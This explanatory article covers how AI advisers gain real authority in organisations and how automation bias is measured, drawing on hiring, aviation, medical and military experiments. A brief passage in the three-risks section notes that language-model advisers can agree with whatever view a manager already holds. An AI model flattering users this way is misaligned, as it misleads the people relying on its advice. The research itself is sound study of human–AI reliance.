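# Risks of AI advisers in organisational decision-making: authority, entrenchment and automation bias

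## How AI advice enters an organisation's decisions

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a decision that a person or body formally takes. The output may be a score, ranking, recommendation or written advice. For example, a loan officer might read a credit score before approving a loan, or a board might read a market analysis drafted by a chatbot. The loan officer and the board keep the right to decide otherwise. Researchers in psychology, economics, computer science and law study how such advice changes decisions, and how it can do harm even when the adviser is usually right.

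A bank's fraud software acts alone when it blocks a card payment within a second, without anyone reviewing the block first. It acts as an adviser when it puts the payment on an analyst's list instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, treats recommending and executing as different responsibilities, because permission to act directly removes an opportunity for prior review. A single product can do both. A hiring tool acts alone when it rejects every applicant below a certain score, and advises when it passes the rest to a recruiter.

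### Predictive advisers and language-model advisers

A predictive adviser estimates something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default or how well an applicant fits a post. Its builders fix the question in advance, and the answer is usually a number or a rank. A loan officer who is given a 12% risk of default still has to decide what to do about it.

A language-model adviser uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge amounts of text and writes replies to users. It can draft a strategy memo or answer a manager's question about whether to close a branch. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) distinguishes predictions, which are inputs to a decision, from a language model's recommendations, which propose an action and give reasons for it. Park argues that once managers short of time routinely receive such proposals, they begin,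 in effect, to delegate their judgement to the model rather than use it as support.

The two kinds of advice also differ in how easily an organisation can check them and how much it can control them. A lender learns within a few years whether borrowers with a given score repaid, but a company that leaves a market on a chatbot's advice never learns what would have happened if it had stayed. A lender that builds its own scoring model also chooses what the model predicts. A firm that rents a language model can change only its own prompts and procedures, and the vendor's training limits what the model will recommend.

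The two kinds are often used together. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes language models that rewrite weak job descriptions, extract detailed requirements and compare candidates, giving written reasons, while smaller ranking models handle most of the traffic.

### One hiring decision, stage by stage

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a real vacancy for a junior front-end engineer that drew 34,493 applications. Applicants were randomly assigned to either an interview with an AI system from the recruitment platform micro1 or conventional screening. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

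Hiring starts with someone defining the job. On micro1, the employer supplies a job description, and the software turns it into a list of skills and an interview plan. Elsewhere, AI may help to write the requirements. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed that they had final authority. Yet AI was defining job qualifications and creating the rubrics for judging interviews, often before anyone realised that a decision was under way. The researchers call it an "invisible architect". A sample of 22 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but it is clear how AI can affect the outcome this way. If theLLM-drafted description requires a computing degree, self-taught programmers are ruled out before they apply.

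The next step is gathering evidence. Software parses each CV to extract skills, dates and job titles, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes that varied layouts and phrasing still make this hard. A qualification that the parser misses may be invisible at every later stage. micro1's AI interview lasted 30 to 40 minutes and included a short coding task, and about three-quarters of the applicants invited never completed it. For those who did, the software rated each skill on a four-point scale and produced an overall score out of 100. About 21% of them had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of skill classifications, which gives some reason to trust the ratings.

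By this point the adviser is largely generating the options. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a recruitment firm whose matching tool searches a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. Recruiters check the list and add people from other sources, but adding people takes more work than using the list they already have. In the front-end engineer's case, recruiters received thousands of applications, and Aka and colleagues regard some filtering by rule of thumb as unavoidable. A recruiter could, for example, look only at people who had finished the AI interview and met the platform's pass mark.

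Recruiters in the conventional group also had an adviser, a Resume Score that measured how well each CV matched the job. Ranking matters most when recruiters can't read every CV. With thousands of CVs and limited interview slots, the order strongly influences which ones they read.

The recommendation condenses the evidence. Recruiters on micro1 receive the skill ratings, the overall score, an automated proctoring score (a check on cheating) and a link to the full video and transcript. They typically do not use the link, so they usually base their shortlists on the software's assessment of the interview.

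A hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates and made the final decision to pass or fail each one. The researchers withheld the AI reports from the managers, so their decisions were independent, which may not be true in ordinary hiring. Even an independent manager can correct only the mistake of shortlisting a weak candidate, because a strong candidate whom the software ranked nine-thousandth never gets an interview.

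A firm sees job performance only months after hiring, and only for the people it hired. It does have a record of scores, shortlists and verdicts, which it can use to train the next model. Aka and colleagues, who had no data on productivity or retention after hiring, used the files of 4,372 earlier candidates to build and test models that predict who will pass a final interview. Such a model learns which candidates managers approved of, out of those they met, and these may not be the people who would have done the job well.

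### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but will approve it if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing, for fear of picking something worse. Overload and urgency make this more likely, and a recruiter with thousands of files faces both.

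In the hiring case, the recruiter and the manager hold all the formal authority, and the recruiter may open any file, even the nine-thousandth. Hiring managers also kept most of the real authority over the finalists: in a companion experiment on four other vacancies, they failed more than half of the candidates whom recruiters had shortlisted with the help of AI reports. But most of the real authority over the thousands of applicants who never reached an interview lay with whatever had sorted the files.

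Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates with their own careers and preferences. Park applies the idea to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. The pattern extends beyond hiring. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the examples of a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers.

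An organisation's rules can increase the adviser's influence. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that employees may have to follow a system's recommendations even when they distrust it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a useful test of whether approval is meaningful: the person approving must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and, in practice, override the recommendation or pass it up the hierarchy. It is doubtful whether the recruiter who could open the transcript but never has the time meets this test.

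### How many organisations use AI

The polling company Gallup found that, in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Almost half of employees (49%) said their organisation had integrated AI tools to improve its practices.

Surveys of businesses give lower figures. The Census Bureau asks American firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that had at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that the latest figure was 25.0%. Use is much higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*,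 Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. Willison also found that since 19 October, following a presidential order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. It is unclear how much the new term affects the answers.

All of these figures measure the use of AI rather than reliance on its advice. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts the same as one who lets it choose a supplier. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, which had a response rate of about 10%. Writing and editing was by far the most common task for generative AI, at 85%, compared with 50% for finding information or technical help. About 18% of firms used AI, and some 45% of those used it in strategy and business development, which is roughly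 8% of all firms. "Use" in strategy could still mean anything from polishing slides to following a recommendation.

The surveys may also miss advisers. A manager who buys credit scores from an outside bureau may not think of them as AI. Aka and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of employers had adopted some form of AI-assisted hiring. That is hard to reconcile with the Census figures unless the research covers mainly large employers or counts very simple software.

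### Why organisations want advisers

Much of an AI adviser's appeal is that it saves managers' limited attention. Park lists four uses: sorting incoming cases, proposing options that would otherwise take extensive searching to find, condensing long documents, and testing a plan against objections. Even an imperfect adviser can be useful for these tasks.

AI advice also appeals to organisations because it is consistent. In the conventional hiring process that Aka and colleagues describe, recruiters have no fixed rule or scoring rubric, so two of them may weigh the same CV differently. The AI interview applies one method to every candidate for a role, which makes candidates easier to compare but also means that any fault in the method affects all of them.

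The evidence on whether AI speeds up hiring is mixed. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, 2025) reports a company's test of its own hiring assistant, which needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed reported only marginal efficiency gains.

The best argument for AI advisers is that they often predict better than unaided people, so a firm that refused all such advice would, in some settings at least, make worse choices. In the companion experiment by Aka and colleagues, 46% of the candidates shortlisted with AI interview reports passed the final interview, against 29% of those shortlisted without them, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5. For the front-end vacancy the difference was 20 points, but with a standard error of 11.8 it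 could plausibly be chance. Both experiments covered junior technical jobs, where CVs are least informative, and the researchers consider the gains the upper end of what an AI interview can deliver. Aka and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Hoffman and others in which managers who overrode an algorithm's job-test score hired people who left sooner.

### Three risks

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. A good track record strengthens the bias, because a recruiter who has found the adviser right fifty times has little reason to open the transcript for the fifty-first candidate, even if the adviser misread that candidate's answers. People who expect the system to flag problems may also stop looking for them, and so be misled when it flags nothing. Experimenters can measure the bias by observing what people do when the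 advice is wrong, but inside a company nobody may know which advice was wrong.

Authority can also shift to the AI adviser without anyone deciding that it should. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while overriding it may require a written explanation and a willingness to take the blame if things go badly. A manager who privately disagrees may therefore sign anyway. The manager still has the formal right to refuse, and the organisation records the decision as a human one. Some managers may come to like this arrangement because they can point to the computer's recommendation instead of defending a choice themselves.

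An AI adviser can entrench an organisation's past practices, making them harder to question or change, by repeating them as apparently neutral advice. An adviser that learns from a company's earlier hires, for example, will tend to favour people who resemble them. Colleagues can argue with a senior manager who always prefers graduates of two universities, because they know whose preference it is, but the same preference built into a score looks like a finding about merit. The people hired on the adviser's recommendation then become part of the record from which its successor learns. Language-model advisers can also narrow an organisation's choices by giving many firms the same fashionable answer or by agreeing with whatever view the manager already holds.

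## What automation bias is and how it is measured

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Investigators attributed many accidents to human error, so the industry and its regulators moved more and more cockpit work to computers, which planned routes, monitored the engines and recommended actions. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied whether these computers led people into new kinds of error. In 1992, Mosier and two colleagues had used a flight simulator to present an emergency in which the automated monitor indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. A crew that followed the monitor without reading the instruments could shut down its only good engine.

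In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied a similar question in process control, the running of industrial plants from a control room. They had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to the automatic system. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) sum up Lee and Moray's finding as a trade-off between trust and self-confidence, in which people tend to go along with a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

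Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a loan officer approves a loan because the software misread the applicant's income. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a loan officer overlooks a clumsily forged payslip because the fraud software raised no alert. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because there is no recommendation on file to question.

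### The 1999 flight experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared 80 students on a simulated flight task, half of whom had help from a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka explains in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, that each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a map for points at which to report the aircraft's position, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, 100 events called for a response.

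The automated aid prompted its users correctly on 88 of these events. It gave no prompt on six, allowing an omission error, and a wrong instruction on another six, allowing a commission error. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Anyone who checked them could therefore catch every failure.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. They still did better on the task as a whole than students without the aid.

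| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Users of the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasises that the unaided students did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. Both accounts fit the events on which the aid failed, but the aided students gave more correct responses overall. Automation bias can be strong even when the advice improves decisions on balance. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious each error is, since one missed engine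 fire may matter more than eleven prompt responses to a gauge.

The participants were students doing a simple task, and their aid failed far more often than an airline would tolerate. The errors were hard to reduce, however. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two. Having a second person made no significant difference to either error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen.

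### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and describes many interacting causes of automation bias, from professional experience to the difficulty of checking the AI's output. Four explanations recur in this literature, and each makes a different prediction.

One possible cause of automation bias is that people tend to avoid the mental work of checking when they already have an answer. If so, people who make the error will not have looked at the evidence, and they will look at it more often when checking becomes easier or a correct answer becomes more valuable. Experimenters can test this by recording which files or gauges a person consulted.

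People may instead see the contrary evidence but discount it because they believe the machine knows better. If so, their errors should persist when that evidence is in plain view, and should become rarer when the experimenter attributes the same advice to a colleague.

In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed automation bias to divided attention. They linked the bias to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and argued that attention is central to both. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling, so removing the other tasks should reduce errors even if the person's opinion of the machine stays the same. Romeo and Conti point out that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, especially if the advice is hard to verify, so competing tasks cannot be the whole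 explanation. Attention can also fail when a person looks at a gauge without taking in the reading. An experimenter can detect this by tracking the person's gaze and asking afterwards what the gauge showed.

The last of the four is anchoring, the tendency of a number seen first to pull later estimates towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number has this effect. Anchoring does not require special respect for machines, so a colleague's figure should pull as strongly as a computer's. The pull should also weaken when people commit to their own estimate before they see the advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether this order matters in an online experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the software's prediction at once and others made their own first, and the two groups did not clearly differ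 in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and think this conclusion needs another look, because the best attainable scores differed between the groups.

Skitka ran three further studies to test whether people fail to check other evidence or check it and discount it. Students read about an emergency in an aircraft (70 students), a car (69) or a nuclear power plant (61), in which a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting indications. Each question stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and the student chose which to follow. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1, so a general preference for the computer would have produced a positive average. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, all effectively zero. In the aircraft study, students mostly chose whichever source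 was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier flight task had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and discounting them.

This is good evidence against a general belief that computers are superior, and the flight experiment adds to it. Its participants thought the aid detected about 81% of events when it actually detected 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. But the written scenarios removed the need to search for information and the competing tasks at once, so they cannot show whether saved effort or divided attention matters more. The averages also hide individual differences, since some students in the aircraft study consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

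Another possible cause is a preference for action. In the power-plant study, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). The aid in the flight task usually recommended doing something, so some of its users' commission errors may have come from wanting to act. A test of automation bias therefore needs some cases in which the machine wrongly recommends doing nothing.

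These causes can also work together. In the flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, the students reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

### Recording a judgement before and after the advice

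Counting how often people agree with the adviser is not enough to detect automation bias, because a recruiter who rejects the same applicants as the software may have read every CV and reached the same view independently. Counting how often people change their minds is not enough either, because changing one's mind is sensible when the adviser is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise this objection to both measures in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They also warn against relying on questionnaires about trust, which measure an attitude rather than reliance, a behaviour. People may trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

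Experiments usually ask for two judgements. The participant studies a case and records a first judgement, then sees the AI's advice and records a final one. The experimenter knows the correct answer, so can sort the cases by whether the first judgement, the advice, both or neither was right. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this procedure.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) stresses that when a person's first judgement already agrees with the advice, the final decision does not show whether they relied on it. Cases in which the two conflict are therefore the informative ones. If there are only two possible answers, either the first judgement or the advice must be right, and the person can keep their judgement or switch, which gives four outcomes.

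| Who was right at first | Person keeps own judgement | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| The adviser | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice that people accept after a wrong first judgement:

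relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that people resist after a correct first judgement:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person who always did this would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Low relative self-reliance is the usual sign of automation bias. Low relative AI reliance suggests algorithm aversion, the rejection or underweighting of automated advice that would have improved the decision. Algorithm aversion can follow a visible mistake by the system, and Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can be particularly damaging to trust. One person can score low on both measures, accepting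 bad advice in some cases and refusing good advice in others.

Many decisions concern an amount rather than a choice between two answers. Researchers then often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units, the adviser forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 120. The weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although 50% would generally be reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It also does not measure who was right. A weight of 0.5 could equally reflect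 anchoring or a sensible decision to average two independent forecasts.

The two-judgement procedure makes experiments less realistic. Many loan officers see the score as soon as they open the file, and asking them to commit to a judgement first may make them think harder than they normally would. The procedure also works poorly for omission errors, because an adviser that flags nothing gives the person no recommendation to accept or refuse. The 1999 experiment measured these errors better by planting problems that the aid would miss and giving a comparison group the same problems without the aid. Recent experiments also provide less evidence about experienced staff than about the general public. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used simulated advice rather than a working AI system.

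### A worked example with 1,000 decisions

Suppose a person and an adviser judge the same 1,000 loan applications, and each application has one correct answer, approve or reject. The adviser is right in 90% of cases and the person in 80%. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is wrong 10% of the time whether the person is right or wrong.

The adviser and the person are both right in 720 cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000) and both wrong in 20. They conflict in the other 260, with the adviser right in 180 and the person in 80. The two would therefore agree in 740 cases, or 74%, even if the person never saw the advice.

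What the person gains from the advice depends on how they handle the 260 conflicts, assuming that they leave the other cases alone.

| Approach to the conflicts | Good advice followed (of 180) | Bad advice followed (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the adviser | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Follow half, at random | 90 | 40 | 850 |
| Follow about 72%, at random | 129 | 57 | 872 |
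| Always follow | 180 | 80 | 900 |
| Follow 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad | 162 | 24 | 938 |

The person in the last row and the person who follows about 72% of the advice at random both follow it in 186 conflicts. Yet one makes 66 more correct decisions than the other, entirely because of which advice they follow. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad does best by accepting all of it, because each piece is more likely to be right than wrong, so telling them to be more sceptical would make their decisions worse.

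The ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones does not have to be perfect to be useful. A person who follows 90% of the good recommendations beats the adviser alone as long as they accept fewer than 62 of the 80 bad ones. But someone who accepts only 30% of the bad recommendations still does worse than the adviser alone if they also reject more than about 31% of the good ones.

The same behaviour can produce very different rates of over-reliance. In the last row, the person abandons a correct judgement for bad advice 24 times, which is 2.4% of all decisions but 30% of the 80 cases in which this error was possible. Some researchers also count every case in which the adviser was wrong and the person ended up with the same wrong answer. This adds the 20 cases in which both were wrong from the start and raises the rate to 44 out of 100. Anyone comparing two studies needs to know which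 figure each reports.

The example also shows a problem with the definition of appropriate reliance. Nobody knows at the time of the decision which recommendations are wrong. Someone who always follows the adviser accepts all 80 pieces of bad advice, the highest possible rate of over-reliance, but has made the best available choice if nothing in the files distinguishes the bad advice from the good. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition partly for this reason, and instead judge people against what a rational decision-maker could achieve with the same information. Automation bias can occur only when the person has contrary information to neglect. The 1999 experiment met this condition because the screen showed gauges that the students knew were accurate.

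Guo and colleagues separate two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the adviser too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the loan files contained enough information to sort all 260 conflicts correctly. A person could then make at most 980 correct decisions, by following the adviser in 180 of the conflicts. The person in the last row of the table follows it in 186. Someone who followed it that often but chose the cases as well as possible would accept all the good advice and six pieces of bad advice, and make 974 correct decisions. The reliance loss is therefore six correct decisions, and the discrimination loss is another 36.

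They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Online participants had answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explaining the advice had not helped because it made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this accounted for very little of their lost score. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

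How much a person can gain from better discrimination depends on how often they are right when the adviser is wrong. If the person in the loan example were wrong on every case the adviser got wrong, they could not correct any bad advice, and 900 would be the maximum. An experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews came close to this situation. Guo and colleagues calculated that, because the AI was so much better than the participants, even a perfectly rational person choosing between the AI's judgement and a participant's would have scored only slightly higher than the AI alone.

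## How often professionals follow wrong AI advice

In recent experiments, people followed an AI adviser's mistaken advice from under 10% to about 90% of the time. Much of this variation comes from what the experimenters counted and how hard the mistakes were to spot, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each experiment was set up. The medical experiments come closest to real work because they gave practising professionals tasks from their own jobs.

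### Pathologists and physicians

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests can miss a mutation when the share is too low. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, then repeat it two weeks later with a prediction from a working AI system. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate had been correct followed the AI to an incorrect one.

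In another 29 estimates, the AI's correct prediction led an expert to fix a mistake. Overall, switches across the 25% treatment threshold did slightly more harm than good. Yet the AI reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time. Many small improvements can lower the average error even when a few estimates move to the wrong side of the threshold.

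The 7% is a strict measure because it excludes every case in which the expert was wrong from the start. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two looks at the same image. The figure is a share of all estimates made with the AI's help, so the rate among the AI's wrong predictions alone must be higher. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review of medical studies that put the rate of such reversals at 6% to 11%.

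The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. They made 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in these cases was larger with it, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The experts also moved further towards the AI's predictions in general under the countdown. The difference in error size is only suggestive, because there were just 19 cases in each condition, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the time pressure in a hospital, which comes from a queue of samples.

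Doctors may find a language model's diagnosis harder to resist than a percentage because it comes with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

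Physicians given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If those errors did not lower scores in the other three, the loss of reasoning score in the flawed cases was about 28 points.

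The trial shows that trained doctors do not reliably filter out bad advice, even when they are free to ignore it. Every physician had access to AI recommendations, so the trial does not show how much worse they did with bad advice than they would have done alone. Part of the gap between the two groups comes from the good advice the other group received on the same three cases. A wrong recommendation does not lower the score of a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway, but that physician still scores below a colleague who read the right one.

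### Shortlisting with a biased adviser

Employers often rely on human review to protect applicants from faulty AI hiring tools. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using such tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers correct a tool's racial bias. They analysed the choices of 528 Americans recruited online, who had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with CVs matched for quality. The researchers included a fifth, plainly unqualified candidate to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

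With no AI advice, or with advice that favoured neither group, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For a well-paid job, about 90% of shortlists had a white majority when the AI recommended only the white candidates, compared with about 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Another simulated AI had a milder bias, which the researchers had measured in real language models. For well-paid jobs, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

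The 90% figure is easy to misread, because participants had to choose three of four equally good CVs and the AI recommended only two. Even someone who accepted both recommendations had to add a candidate from the other group, and following the AI did not lower the quality of the shortlist. A reviewer with one minute per CV and no strong preference might reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie. The harm appears only over many decisions, when the same group keeps losing the ties. Reading each file carefully would not have exposed the problem, because a single shortlist of two white men and one Black man contains no visible error.

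Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still moved towards the candidates the AI favoured. Few of the participants in the experiment were professional recruiters, but those with more hiring experience were no better at resisting the bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human review can pass on a bias almost unchanged, but weaker evidence about what recruiters do when one candidate is clearly better than another.

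### Online workers and military cadets

Much review work consists of checking information that software has extracted from documents. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and included deliberate errors. Each worker could see the original table and the rules for reading it.

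Workers approved 18% of the errors that involved a garbled number and about 23% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They approved 69% of the conceptual errors, which broke one of the rules.

Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so some of these approvals may reflect confusion rather than deference to the AI. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required understanding two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. People who mainly deferred to the AI would have approved the figure.

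Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the other workers (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those with a favourable view of it missed more of its errors than sceptics did, although the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 295 people who judged whether photographs of faces were real or synthetic. The guidance they received was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Among those who believed it came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were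 worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people had no such effect on those who believed the guidance came from humans.

Military training might make people more obedient to a system or more careful with it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

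In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

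Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in the five practice rounds, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The adjustment should allow for this difference, but probably not perfectly, because five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

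The cadets changed their answers about as often when the adviser was an AI as when it was a human. They changed them nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

### Executives forecasting a share price

There is much less evidence about senior managers. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and half discussed the question with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

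The experiment covered a one-month forecast for one share, so the optimistic forecasts could have been more accurate if Nvidia's shares had done better. The executives also used a version of ChatGPT from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable. Everyone consulted either ChatGPT or colleagues, so the results cannot show how the executives would have done if they had reconsidered their forecasts alone.

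The researchers also did not plant a wrong recommendation, so the study does not directly measure automation bias. They suggest several reasons for the result, including ChatGPT's dependence on past trends, its air of authority and the restraining effect of a group discussion, but comparing two groups cannot separate these effects. The finding about confidence has some support from the study of pathologists, whose confidence also rose when they had AI help, from an average of 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. They relied on the AI more when they felt more confident.

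### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it still outperformed human forecasters. This became the standard example of algorithm aversion. Rejecting good advice can be as serious as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

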